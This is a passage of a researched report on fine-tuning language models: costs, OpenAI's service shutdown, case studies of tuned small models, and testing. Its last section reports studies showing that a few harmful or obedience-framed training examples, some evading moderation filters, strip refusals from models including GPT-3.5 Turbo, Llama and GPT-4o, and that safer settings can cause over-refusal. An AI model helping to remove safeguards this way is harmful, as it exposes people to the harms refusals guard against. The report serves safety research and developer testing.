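Comparisons of finished medical products are harder to interpret. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study published in June 2026 that compared three general models with two products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on two standard benchmarks and on 100 real questions from physicians. Other physicians judged the answers to those questions without knowing the source of each one. OpenEvidence accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest and argued that the general models had probably been trained on the benchmark answers. The researchers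 stood by their work. A later study favoured OpenEvidence, but the company had helped collect the data and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

The physicians' blind judgements are the strongest part of the first study because they don't depend on the disputed benchmarks. But these products differ in their models, sources, search systems and layout, so neither study can isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

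### When does a shorter prompt pay for training?

A company may want to fine-tune even when prompting works, because training can replace instructions and examples that it would otherwise pay to send with every call. The number of calls needed to recover the cost is

calls = cost of the project ÷ (tokens removed per call × price per token)

Suppose a $20,000 fine-tuning project removes 2,000 tokens from each prompt, and the model costs $1 per million input tokens. Each call then saves $0.002, so the project recovers its cost after 10 million calls.

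| Calls per day | Time to recover $20,000 | If repeated text costs a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 900 years | About 9,000 years |
| 1,000 | 27 years | 270 years |
| 100,000 | 100 days | 2.7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 10 days | 100 days |

The last column accounts for caching. When many prompts begin with the same text, a provider can store its work on that text and charge less for reusing it. The instructions that training would remove are usually part of this repeated text, so caching reduces the saving from removing them, and the saving takes longer to cover the cost of training.

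A more expensive model shortens the payback time, but not by enough to matter to an individual. At $5 per million tokens without caching, someone making 30 calls a day would still need about 180 years to break even. Newer models may also need shorter prompts, which would leave less text for fine-tuning to remove. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends shorter prompts that describe the desired result, and warns developers against carrying over every instruction they wrote for older models.

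The $20,000 in this calculation leaves out the upkeep of a tuned model and the risk that training will weaken its refusals, both of which make fine-tuning harder to justify.

### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

In April 2024, OpenAI predicted in *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* that the great majority of organisations would develop models tailored to their industry, business or task. Two years later, it began closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it excluded existing customers that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027.

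A fine-tuned model stops working when OpenAI retires the model it is based on, which will happen soon for many of them. OpenAI is scheduled to remove fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano on 23 October 2026. It is scheduled to retire the main GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and their mini versions, along with any fine-tuned copies, on 14 January 2027. A customer who trains one of these models just before the January training deadline will have little more than a week to use it.

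Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes OpenAI's emailed explanation to developers. OpenAI said it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning" because newer models such as GPT-5.5 were "much better at following instructions and formats" and "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster".

Developers raised some fair objections. In a forum thread titled *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one asked whether the money spent on tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted once OpenAI retired the model. Any of that cost not recovered by the January shutdown will be wasted. Another complained that OpenAI's new models had become much more expensive in 2026. Higher prices weaken the claim that prompting is cheaper, because each token removed from a prompt saves more money. The same developer regretted losing the chance to experiment,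 which better prompting would not restore. In a second thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a developer suspected that OpenAI wanted to save money and said the change removed much of the reason to use its services.

OpenAI's statement about falling demand is useful evidence because the company can see what its customers do. But OpenAI also affects demand by deciding which models customers can tune. One developer noted that supervised fine-tuning was available only for versions of GPT-4.1, so customers had to choose between a tuned older model and an untuned newer one. Many would prefer the newer one even if fine-tuning still worked well. OpenAI also has to weigh the cost of running the service against other uses of its computers, regardless of whether a particular customer would benefit from fine-tuning.

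Other companies have continued to offer fine-tuning. In February 2026, before OpenAI's notice, Microsoft extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers. Hundreds of customers were using tuned versions, according to its post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*. Sawers reported in May that Google still offered fine-tuning for its Gemini models and Amazon for Claude. Anyone can still fine-tune an open-weight model.

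Sawers also quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes software for monitoring AI systems. Voss says that a few companies with their own machine-learning teams, such as the makers of the coding tool Cursor, are training models more than ever, while most others now leave the model unchanged and improve the prompts, tools and tests around it.

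## Which jobs still call for a fine-tuned model?

Fine-tuning is most likely to earn its cost when:

- the task is narrow and its rules have stopped changing
- it runs often enough for a small saving per call to repay the project
- a fair test has shown that prompting a current model is too inaccurate, too slow or too expensive
- the team has enough good examples, or a program that can check answers
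- somebody will maintain the result

Volume matters less when a large model isn't an option at all, for example on a phone that has to work offline.

### Replacing a large model on one task

The online tutoring company Preply had a job that fits this list. Its software reads transcripts of English lessons and tracks each learner's grammar. For every sentence, a model has to name which of 34 grammar concepts appear, copy out the exact words that show each one, and judge whether the learner used it correctly. The pilot used GPT-5.4 with a 3,810-token prompt explaining the task, and it cost too much to offer to more than a small fraction of learners. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales, 2026) describes its replacement, a fine-tuned Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion weights and a 375-token prompt.

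The comparison used 689 sentences that people had annotated. A model's annotation counted only if the concept, the words and the judgement were all correct.

| Model | Share of its annotations that were right | Share of the right annotations it found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, untuned | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 67.8% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, fine-tuned | 82.7% | 85.2% |

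The small model also ran this step for about 6% of what GPT-5.4 had cost, not counting transcription and the occasional request still sent to GPT-5.4.

The small model beat GPT-5.4 even though GPT-5.4 supplied its training labels. GPT-5.4 had more help when it prepared those labels. It reviewed one sentence at a time, with hints from grammar-parsing software, and another program then rejected labels that broke the rules. When Celikik and colleagues trained the same small model on the pilot's raw output, it found only 44.5% of the right annotations. Much of the gain therefore came from better data, and a prompted model given the same hints might also have improved, though at a higher price.

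Other comparisons also favour small tuned models, but the gap depends on how well the large model was prompted. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, tested models on naming the relation between two people, places or organisations in a sentence. On general text, a tuned Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights scored 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5.4, given only a minimal prompt without examples, scored 0.69. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) also tried prompts with five examples. With these prompts, the best large model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 3.7 and 3.3 points below a tuned 3-billion-weight Llama on two sets of documents.

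Lower running costs may justify training a model even if a lead of three or four points does not. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that small tuned models matched or beat prompted large ones at sorting text into fixed categories, at a tenth to a hundredth of the running cost. It still recommends a large model when the categories keep changing.

A team can also combine a small trained model with a large general one. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026) at Walmart trained a small classifier to sort survey comments into 16 topics and sent GPT-3.5 only the comments the classifier was unsure about. Together, the two models scored 97.5%, compared with 96% for the classifier alone, and cost 4.4% as much to run as GPT-3.5 alone. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these figures are a poor guide to today's large models, but the same division of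 work would suit a newer model equally well.

### Waiting until the task settles

Fine-tuning a model before the rules are settled wastes money, because each change to the rules means training again. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026) describes a system for home-care agencies that decides which caregivers to contact about an open shift. An early version approved only 2 of 49 candidates, and a one-line change to the prompt raised that to 40. Retraining a model for every such change would have taken days or weeks.

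Once the rules had settled, Wang trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 11,621 decisions that GPT-5.4-nano had made in production. The tuned model matched 91.3% of the recorded decisions held out from training. When Wang reran a sample of the decisions, GPT-5.4-nano matched its own earlier ones only 72.7% of the time. A professional scheduler then reviewed the 77 cases where the tuned model's decision differed from the recorded one, without knowing which model had made which decision, and preferred the tuned model's in 48.

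Wang estimates that the tuned model would cost $0.19 to $0.38 per thousand decisions at full use, compared with $1.90 to $7.70 for GPT-5.4-nano. The evidence on quality is weaker, because it comes from one scheduler and the model had not yet handled live requests. The tuned model also approved 27.3% of the caregivers the scheduler would have rejected, up from 19.9% with the old system. An agency that worries more about unsuitable caregivers than about missed ones might prefer the old system.

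### Phones and private networks

Phones only have room for small models, which are much worse than large ones at following instructions for a new task. *Data-driven Clustering and Merging of Adapters for On-device Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers often fine-tune a separate LoRA adapter for each task, although storage limits how many a phone can hold.

Google DeepMind's *FunctionGemma* is a model of 270 million weights that turns requests into commands for a device. Google offers it as a starting point for further training. On Google's own test of phone commands, fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 58% to 85%, VentureBeat reports. (Google DeepMind describes this as a 47% improvement, which is relative to the starting score.)

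Phones can even do the training, which lets them learn from personal data without sending it anywhere. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) trained corrections for three models on phones, using a benchmark of personalised tasks. The corrected models scored 21 to 29 points above the untuned ones and within about one point of models whose corrections were trained on ordinary graphics processors. One pass through the data took three to nine hours, depending on the model.

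Privacy alone doesn't require fine-tuning. A bank that can't send documents outside its network can run a large open-weight model inside it, if it has the hardware. If the bank has only modest machines, fine-tuning a small model becomes attractive. All the models that Christou and Tsoumakas tuned, including those with 3 billion weights, can run on a single consumer graphics card.

### Languages and data that pretraining missed

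Fine-tuning has had mixed results for translation, though it seems well suited to languages the model saw little of in pretraining, where a prompt has little knowledge to draw on. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) found that fine-tuning on 100,000 sentence pairs per direction was enough to make a Llama model competitive. It also found that models already specialised for translation did worse than a general one. One of them, trained mainly on ten widely used languages, could hardly produce meaningful text in anything but English.

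In *Leveraging the Cross-Domain & Cross-Linguistic Corpus for Low Resource NMT* (2025), a fine-tuned dedicated translation model with 600 million weights gave the best results for Bhili, a language of western India, beating much larger general models tuned on the same data. Large models given examples in the prompt were also competitive, especially when translating out of Bhili.

Fine-tuning on too few examples can make a model slightly worse. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), tuning made translation from Kurdish and Bemba into English a little worse, perhaps because the model already wrote good English and had little to gain. Some languages have too little text for training at all. For these, *BYOL* (2026) translates the user's text into English, has a model answer in English, and translates the answer back.

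Fine-tuning is often a better fit for unusual kinds of data, because their patterns repeat. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) trained models to extract merchants' names and other details from payment records, and a Qwen model with 4 billion weights scored 96.6%. *Efficient domain-adaptation of Whisper on resource constrained devices* (2026) tuned small speech-recognition models for mobile devices and found clear gains on speech with set phrases and specialist vocabulary.

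### Strict output formats

Software that reads a model's answers may fail if a bracket or a field is missing. Before fine-tuning, Preply's 0.8-billion-weight model produced unreadable output for at least three quarters of the test sentences. Afterwards, it failed on one of 2,977. Fine-tuning cut malformed answers from 23% to none in Wang's 8-billion-weight model, but a 4-billion-weight version still failed 12% of the time.

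Large models rarely need this help now. In Preply's test, every answer from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol was readable. A strict format is therefore mainly a reason to fine-tune a small model that a team has already chosen for its price or speed. *SLM Finetuning for Natural Language to Domain Specific Code Generation in Production* (2026) describes a company whose software used GPT-4 and retrieval to turn plain requests into workflows in the company's own programming language. Searching for documents and processing the long prompts often made the software too slow, so the team fine-tuned small models to write the language directly.

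### Answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can score each attempt. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that such a program takes little compute and gives the same score every time. A reward model only approximates what people want, and training can push a model to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

A small team can do this kind of fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) used one machine with four GPUs to train a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to answer questions by searching. The model's average share of exactly right answers rose from 9.2% to between 27% and 31% in the main comparison, and to 35% in the best run. Six of the seven test sets came from sources it had not trained on. Rewarding partly correct answers worked better than rewarding only exact ones.

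The coding company Cursor is at the other extreme. It took Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights, trained it on a lot more code and then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the resulting model, Composer 2, scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, up from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 and close to GPT-5.4's 63.9. The gain was smaller on public tests. On one, Composer 2 scored 73.7, barely above the 73.0 that Kimi's developer had reported. Training on tasks like Cursor's own probably helped most with that kind of work, which is what Cursor's customers pay for.

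Training on ordinary examples may be enough even when a program can check the answers. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) built a set of puzzles about diagnosing failed AI training runs. After supervised training on 1,200 worked solutions, the model scored 0.785 on the hard questions. Adding reinforcement learning improved results on familiar kinds of problem by 0.22 points out of 100, too little to distinguish from chance. Reinforcement learning works by favouring the better of several attempts, but the model's remaining mistakes were mostly the same on every attempt, so there was rarely a better one to favour.

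Customer service also has a measurable result, but the best-known example comes from a vendor. Intercom trained its own model, Apex, to write answers for Fin, the support chatbot it sells. By Intercom's figures, which VentureBeat published, Apex resolves 73.1% of customers' problems without human help, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4. Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* credits the company's 60-person AI group and its large store of past conversations. But the podcast Chain of Thought's summary of an interview with Intercom's AI chief attributes most of Fin's earlier rise from 30% to nearly 70% to search and other surrounding systems. A company without a large AI team should probably improve those systems first.

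### How many examples, and how to test the result

Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, a guide for app developers, suggests 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. *Trained Miniatures* (2025) cites a finding that small models needed 10 to 1,000 labelled examples on average to match large ones at sorting text. The projects described above generally used far more examples.

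| Task | Training examples |
|---|---|
| Diagnosing failed training runs (Sagtani and Garg) | 1,200 |
| Choosing caregivers (Wang) | 11,621 |
| Sorting survey comments (Mathur and colleagues) | 21,000 |
| Annotating grammar (Celikik and colleagues) | About 187,000 |
| Naming relations (Christou and Tsoumakas) | Up to 200,000 |

These are the amounts the teams had, and some might have managed with fewer. Labels can be the largest expense. Mathur and colleagues put the cost of their classifier at about $11,000, mostly for people's time. GPT-3.5 could sort 10,000 comments for $16 with a plain prompt, so $11,000 would have paid for nearly 7 million.

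Training for too long on the same examples causes overfitting. The model learns their accidental details, so it keeps improving on them while getting worse at new cases. A team can catch this by setting some examples aside before training and testing the model on them as it learns. In *How Small Can You Go?*, test scores usually peaked after about four or five passes through the data, and some later versions did worse. A team that picks the best version this way needs a second set of unused examples for the final score, because the chosen version may have scored well on the first set by chance.

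The set-aside examples must also be kept separate from the training data. Celikik and colleagues removed every test sentence from their training data. Wang kept decisions from the same batch on the same side of the split, because near-copies on both sides would have made the model look better than it was.

A model's output needs to be read even when its training penalty looks good. Celikik and colleagues used the same recipe on an older Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights. Its penalty on set-aside examples fell smoothly, but 57% of its answers to the test sentences were unreadable. Automatic judges need checking too. GPT-5.5 accepted 99% of GPT-5.4's explanations of grammar mistakes and 94% of the small model's, but after people reviewed the verdicts, the acceptance rate was about 95% for both models.

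### Upkeep

A LoRA correction fits only the weights it was trained with. *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (tianpan.co, 2026), an engineer's blog post, compares a tuned model to a private copy of someone else's software, which is easy to make but hard to keep up to date.

OpenAI customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. But according to Tessl, a company that makes tools for AI-assisted programming, OpenAI will not add new models to its fine-tuning service, so these customers will have to return to prompting or train a different company's model.

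Developers who build for Apple devices had a similar experience. They could train corrections, called adapters, of about 160 megabytes for Apple's on-device language model, but each version of the model needed a new one. In a thread titled *Adapter Training Toolkit* on Apple's forum, a developer asked for the tools for version 27 of Apple's operating systems and was told that Apple no longer supported adapters.

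Prompts also need retesting when a provider retires a model. GPT-5.4-nano, which made the decisions in Wang's training data, shuts down on 1 April 2027. But a team can paste its prompt into the next model the same day. Nobody else can set a shutdown date for a team's open-weight model, but the team has to run it themselves, and newer models may overtake it. In either case, the examples and tests are worth more than the tuned weights because the team can reuse them on the next model.

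### Where custom training is available

Open-weight models offer the most freedom, and the smaller ones need little equipment to train. Christou and Tsoumakas trained each of their models on one consumer graphics card in less than a day. Teams without suitable hardware can pay a provider to train an open-weight model, as Wang did.

According to Tessl, the closed models that could still be fine-tuned in May 2026 included Gemini, through Google's Vertex AI, and Claude, through Amazon Bedrock. OpenAI's remaining customers have few options until its January deadline. Developers in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* noted that o4-mini was the only OpenAI model that accepted reinforcement learning, and that it was due to shut down during 2026.

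### Questions to ask before training

1. Does a current model still fall short on real cases, after a serious attempt with clear instructions, examples and retrieval?
2. Is the problem accuracy, speed, price or privacy, and would a different model solve it?
3. Have the rules of the task stopped changing?
4. Will the model handle enough requests to repay the cost of labels, training and upkeep?
5. Who will check the examples, and which of them will stay out of training for the final test?
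6. Who will retrain the model when its underlying model retires, and can the team keep the weights?
7. Does the tuned model still refuse the requests it should? Apple's guide tells developers to test for safety as well as quality, and a high score on the task says nothing about refusals.

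## How little training does it take to weaken refusals?

Ten training examples chosen for the purpose can remove most of a model's refusals. Ordinary data can also weaken refusals unintentionally, but researchers disagree about how much. Some saw refusals collapse after 100 harmless examples, while others saw almost no change after thousands.

### Deliberate removal with ten examples

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues published the study that started this line of research. OpenAI had recently begun to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Meta had released the weights of Llama 2. Both companies had trained their models to refuse harmful requests, and the team asked whether fine-tuning would weaken those refusals.

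"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, which has 7 billion weights, on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complied. The paper then tested each model on its own set of 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 judged the answers.

| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful-answer rate | Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmful-answer rate |
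|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and the one on Llama-2 adjusted the weights only five times. The team says developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to make such models safe. The test requests were new to the models, so the models had learned to comply in general rather than just memorised a few bad answers. This is the same spillover that makes a training pair about Norway affect an answer about Peru.

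Inspecting training data for harmful content does not always catch examples that weaken refusals. Qi and colleagues wrote ten more examples that contained nothing toxic but encouraged the model to put obedience first. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 answered none of the test requests before training on these examples. Afterwards, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered up to 87.3% and Llama-2 up to 72.1%. This was still deliberate removal, because the team designed the examples to weaken refusals. The team reported its findings to OpenAI before publishing them, so the company had a chance to change its service.

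### Accidental erosion from ordinary data

The same study also examined fine-tuning by developers who mean no harm. The team fine-tuned the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and helpful answers, and trained Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss pictures. Each model went through the data once.

| Ordinary training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
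|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

(GPT-3.5 Turbo's starting rate varies because each dataset came with its own system prompt. The team used the same prompt before and after training, so the comparison within each row is fair.)

Ordinary data weakened refusals much less than harmful data did. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered harmful requests 26 percentage points more often after training on Alpaca's tens of thousands of ordinary examples, and 87 points more often after training on ten harmful ones. Even the smaller increase left the model answering nearly a third of harmful requests, which is a serious problem for a company that only wanted better customer emails.

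With every ordinary dataset, both models complied more often with requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these categories less thoroughly. A developer who tests only a few kinds of request after fine-tuning could easily miss weakened refusals in the others.

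### A collapse after 100 ordinary examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found a far larger drop in refusals after training on far less data. They fully fine-tuned two newer open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 100 or 5,000 examples from Alpaca. They measured refusals using Qi and colleagues' benchmark with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and general knowledge using MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

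| Alpaca examples | Llama, harmful-answer rate | Llama, MMLU | Qwen, harmful-answer rate | Qwen, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| 100 | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| 5,000 | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |

The rate did not rise further between 100 and 5,000 examples, so 100 or fewer must have been enough to remove the refusals. But general knowledge kept falling as the number of examples grew.

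Several checks suggest that the collapse was not limited to one dataset or model. After fine-tuning on 100 examples from Dolly, Llama answered 66.9% of harmful requests and Qwen answered 73.6%. Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent the loss. Guo and colleagues trained some copies on another 256 safety examples and others on about 10,000, which brought the harmful-answer rate down to zero in both cases. After 100 Alpaca examples, the Llama copies answered 85.7% and 59.6% of the harmful requests, respectively. For a Llama model trained to refuse through direct preference optimization, the rate rose from zero to 67.0%.

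The team also tried the Alpaca examples whose effect on the weights least resembled that of harmful data. In most comparisons, these weakened refusals less than random examples did, but the rate still exceeded 52% every time.

But there are good reasons to doubt that 75.4% is typical. The same 100 examples did little harm when the team used LoRA, and each result is an average of only two runs. The drop in safety also looked smaller on another benchmark, StrongReject, which the team used to test the Llama copy trained on 10,000 extra safety examples. Meta's original model answered 44.8% of those requests safely. The extra training raised this to 90.5%, and 100 Alpaca examples lowered it to 47.0%. This ordinary training removed almost all of the added safety but left the model no worse than Meta's original. On Qi and colleagues' requests, the same copy ended up far worse than the original.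 The paper gives no StrongReject result for the original model after fine-tuning, so that benchmark can't confirm the rise from 6.2% to 75.4%.

### Is careless training to blame?

Another reason for doubt is that Llama's MMLU score fell by nearly 14 points after training on 100 examples, which suggests that the training harmed the whole model. A year earlier, Kim, Kwak and colleagues had argued in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) that badly chosen training settings cause much of the loss of refusals, and that training on ordinary data need not weaken them so much.

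These settings are mainly the size of each training step and the number of examples used to compute it. Large steps based on few examples can move the weights far from their starting point. Qi and colleagues had also noticed that larger steps and smaller batches generally led to higher rates of harmful answers, while extra passes through the data did not necessarily do so. Kim and colleagues searched for settings that would preserve refusals without making the model less useful.

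The researchers fine-tuned three models on Dolly, first with common settings and then with the best ones they found. They tested the fine-tuned models on plain harmful requests and on WildJailbreak, a harder set of disguised ones.

| Model | Plain requests, common settings | Plain requests, best settings | Disguised requests, common settings | Disguised requests, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
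| Llama-2, 7B | 16.0% | 4.6% | 57.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 63.5% | 13.3% | 83.1% | 66.7% |
| Phi-3, 3B | 49.0% | 18.3% | 80.0% | 65.7% |

The improvement on plain requests is large. Llama-2's score for following instructions also rose slightly, from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10, so at least for that model the improvement did not come from learning less. With Alpaca in place of Dolly, better settings cut Llama-2's rate from 18.5% to 8.1%, though its instruction score fell from 4.98 to 4.67. Also keeping a running average of the weights during training cut the rate to about 3% on both datasets.

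Disguised requests are more of a problem for the argument. Even with the best settings, the three models answered about half to two thirds of them. Kim and colleagues do not give figures for the models before fine-tuning, so some of these failures may have been there already. Better settings also made the models less willing to answer harmless requests. Llama-2 answered 74.8% of them, down from 80.5%, and Qwen answered 80.0%, down from 88.6%. Part of the apparent gain in safety may therefore be over-refusal.

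Careless settings can't explain the 2023 result, because Qi and colleagues followed Meta's official recommendations for Llama-2 and used much larger batches than Kim and colleagues did in their common-settings run. The harmful-answer rate still reached 16.1% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. A developer who follows the official recommendations can therefore weaken the model's refusals, and finding better settings takes a lot of trial and error. Most teams would also be choosing settings for their own task without testing harmful requests, so they could miss the problem.

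The choice of data also matters, even among datasets that would look harmless to someone reading through them. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2 on Orca, another general collection of instructions, and its harmful-answer rate was zero after 15,000 examples and 0.19% after 50,000. Training on similar amounts of Dolly and Alpaca had produced rates of 16.0% and 18.5%.

The objection carries weight against Guo and colleagues' figure for Llama, because they trained with larger steps than Kim and colleagues' common settings. A developer who ran a few general tests would probably notice the damage and start again. The objection is weaker against the Qwen result, because Qwen lost fewer than 5 points on MMLU while its harmful-answer rate rose by 56 points. A developer could easily accept that model without realising that its refusals had weakened.

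Kim and colleagues repeated the test with ten examples that encourage obedience, and better settings cut the harmful-answer rate from 45.8% to zero. However, someone who wants to remove the refusals has no reason to use those settings. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could require its customers to use them, but nobody can enforce that on a person who has downloaded the weights.

### How much the measurements vary

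Some of the disagreement comes from the measurements. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how much a result changes when only unimportant details of the experiment change. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on an equally large part of Alpaca. They ran each combination five times with different random seeds, which control the chance elements of training, and saved a copy of the model after every pass through the data. Some additional runs brought the total to 150 fine-tuned versions, which they tested on 440 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark.

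Fine-tuning on ordinary data substantially raised the harmful-answer rate for every combination of model and dataset. The team used LoRA and small training steps, so this is further evidence that carelessness alone doesn't explain the effect. But the size of the increase varied even between runs with the same data and settings. In the most extreme case, after four passes through Dolly, one copy of Llama answered 73% of the requests and another answered 82%.

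Even a single copy gave different results from one test to the next. Software usually picks each token partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. Increasing the randomness made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. If a team trains one model and tests it only once, a good result may be due to chance.

Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions, to separate the effect of new text from the effect of training itself. The rate rose far less than it had with the human-written answers, so the content or style of those answers probably caused most of the earlier increase.

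The number of test requests sets another limit on precision. If a model answers a share p of n requests, the usual margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a rate of 75% on 330 requests, the formula gives nearly 5 percentage points in either direction. It covers only chance in which requests were tested, and differences between training runs add more variation. A gap of 5 or 10 points between two fine-tuned models may therefore mean very little. Guo and colleagues' rise of 69 points is far too large to be sampling noise, whatever its cause.

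*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found mostly small changes, which are harder to judge. The researchers trained models with LoRA on tasks that have checkable answers, then kept whichever version did best at the task, as a developer would. They tested these versions on 1,840 safety questions and used a model called Llama Guard to judge the answers. The figures below are harmful-answer rates.

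| Training task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| School maths | 6.9% | 7.0% |
| Science questions with reasoning | 3.6% | 5.7% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 7.8% | 7.1% |
| Multiple-choice science | 6.5% | 35.8% |

Most of these models stayed about as safe as before while learning their tasks. Llama's accuracy at school maths, for example, rose from 45.9% to 68.5%. A smaller Qwen model even became safer after the maths training, going from 27.0% to 8.5% (lower is safer).

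The one alarming figure, 35.8%, is probably misleading. Training on multiple-choice questions had taught the Qwen models to reply with a single letter, and they often answered harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard classed many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard had misclassified a loss of ability as a loss of safety. They recommend that anyone testing a model's refusals also measure whether its answers are still coherent.

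Whether training appeared to weaken refusals could also depend on the test. After training on school maths, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers less often than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more often on another set of requests. For the smallest model, the number of harmful answers often rose while the number of requests it complied with fell, or the reverse, as training continued.

Other research contradicts the reassuring figures. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to protect refusals, reports that ordinary LoRA training on the same school maths problems caused "substantial safety degradation" in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, though less than harmful data did. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama's rate rose by less than 2 points with the same data and method. In Guo and colleagues' study, Llama's rate reached 44.8% after LoRA training on 5,000 Alpaca examples. Different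 settings, data and tests could explain these conflicts, but nobody has yet run the experiments side by side.

So a developer can't predict from the published figures how a particular fine-tuning job will affect refusals. The safest assumption is that it may have weakened them. Running the same requests several times on both the original and the tuned model, and scoring the answers with the same judge, would show whether it has. Reading some of the answers would also catch mistakes like Llama Guard's.

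### Larger, newer and reasoning models

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion weights, which are cheap to train but much less capable than the best current ones. The evidence on larger models comes mainly from deliberate attempts to remove refusals. Fraser and colleagues describe an experiment by Lermen and Rogers-Smith in which Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights went from refusing every unsafe instruction to refusing about 1% of them. Another team removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples. A model's size and the effort put into its safety training evidently gave little protection against these attempts.

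*Illusory Safety* (2025), from the research group FAR.AI, reports the same for OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which customers could fine-tune only through a company's service. It also reports that deliberate fine-tuning removed the safeguards of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers, without making its answers worse. Reasoning does not seem to have protected that model, but one case can't show whether reasoning models are generally easier or harder to alter than others.

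Fine-tuning on OpenAI's service may be less likely to weaken refusals by accident now than when Qi and colleagues tested it. When Fraser and colleagues used the service in 2025 to train GPT-4o mini on Alpaca and Dolly, the model became safer than before training. The service's log recorded a check against OpenAI's usage policies before the new model became available. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had added protections during training or was screening the answers, but they could not tell which. Their result is therefore limited evidence of how well GPT-4o mini would keep its refusals without such protections.

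Those protections were incomplete. When the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini did answer a request for hate speech, some of its replies were more abusive than any the original model had given. *Illusory Safety* had found a few months earlier that deliberate fine-tuning could still weaken GPT-4o's refusals, so a service can apparently protect customers from doing this by accident and still fail to stop an attacker.

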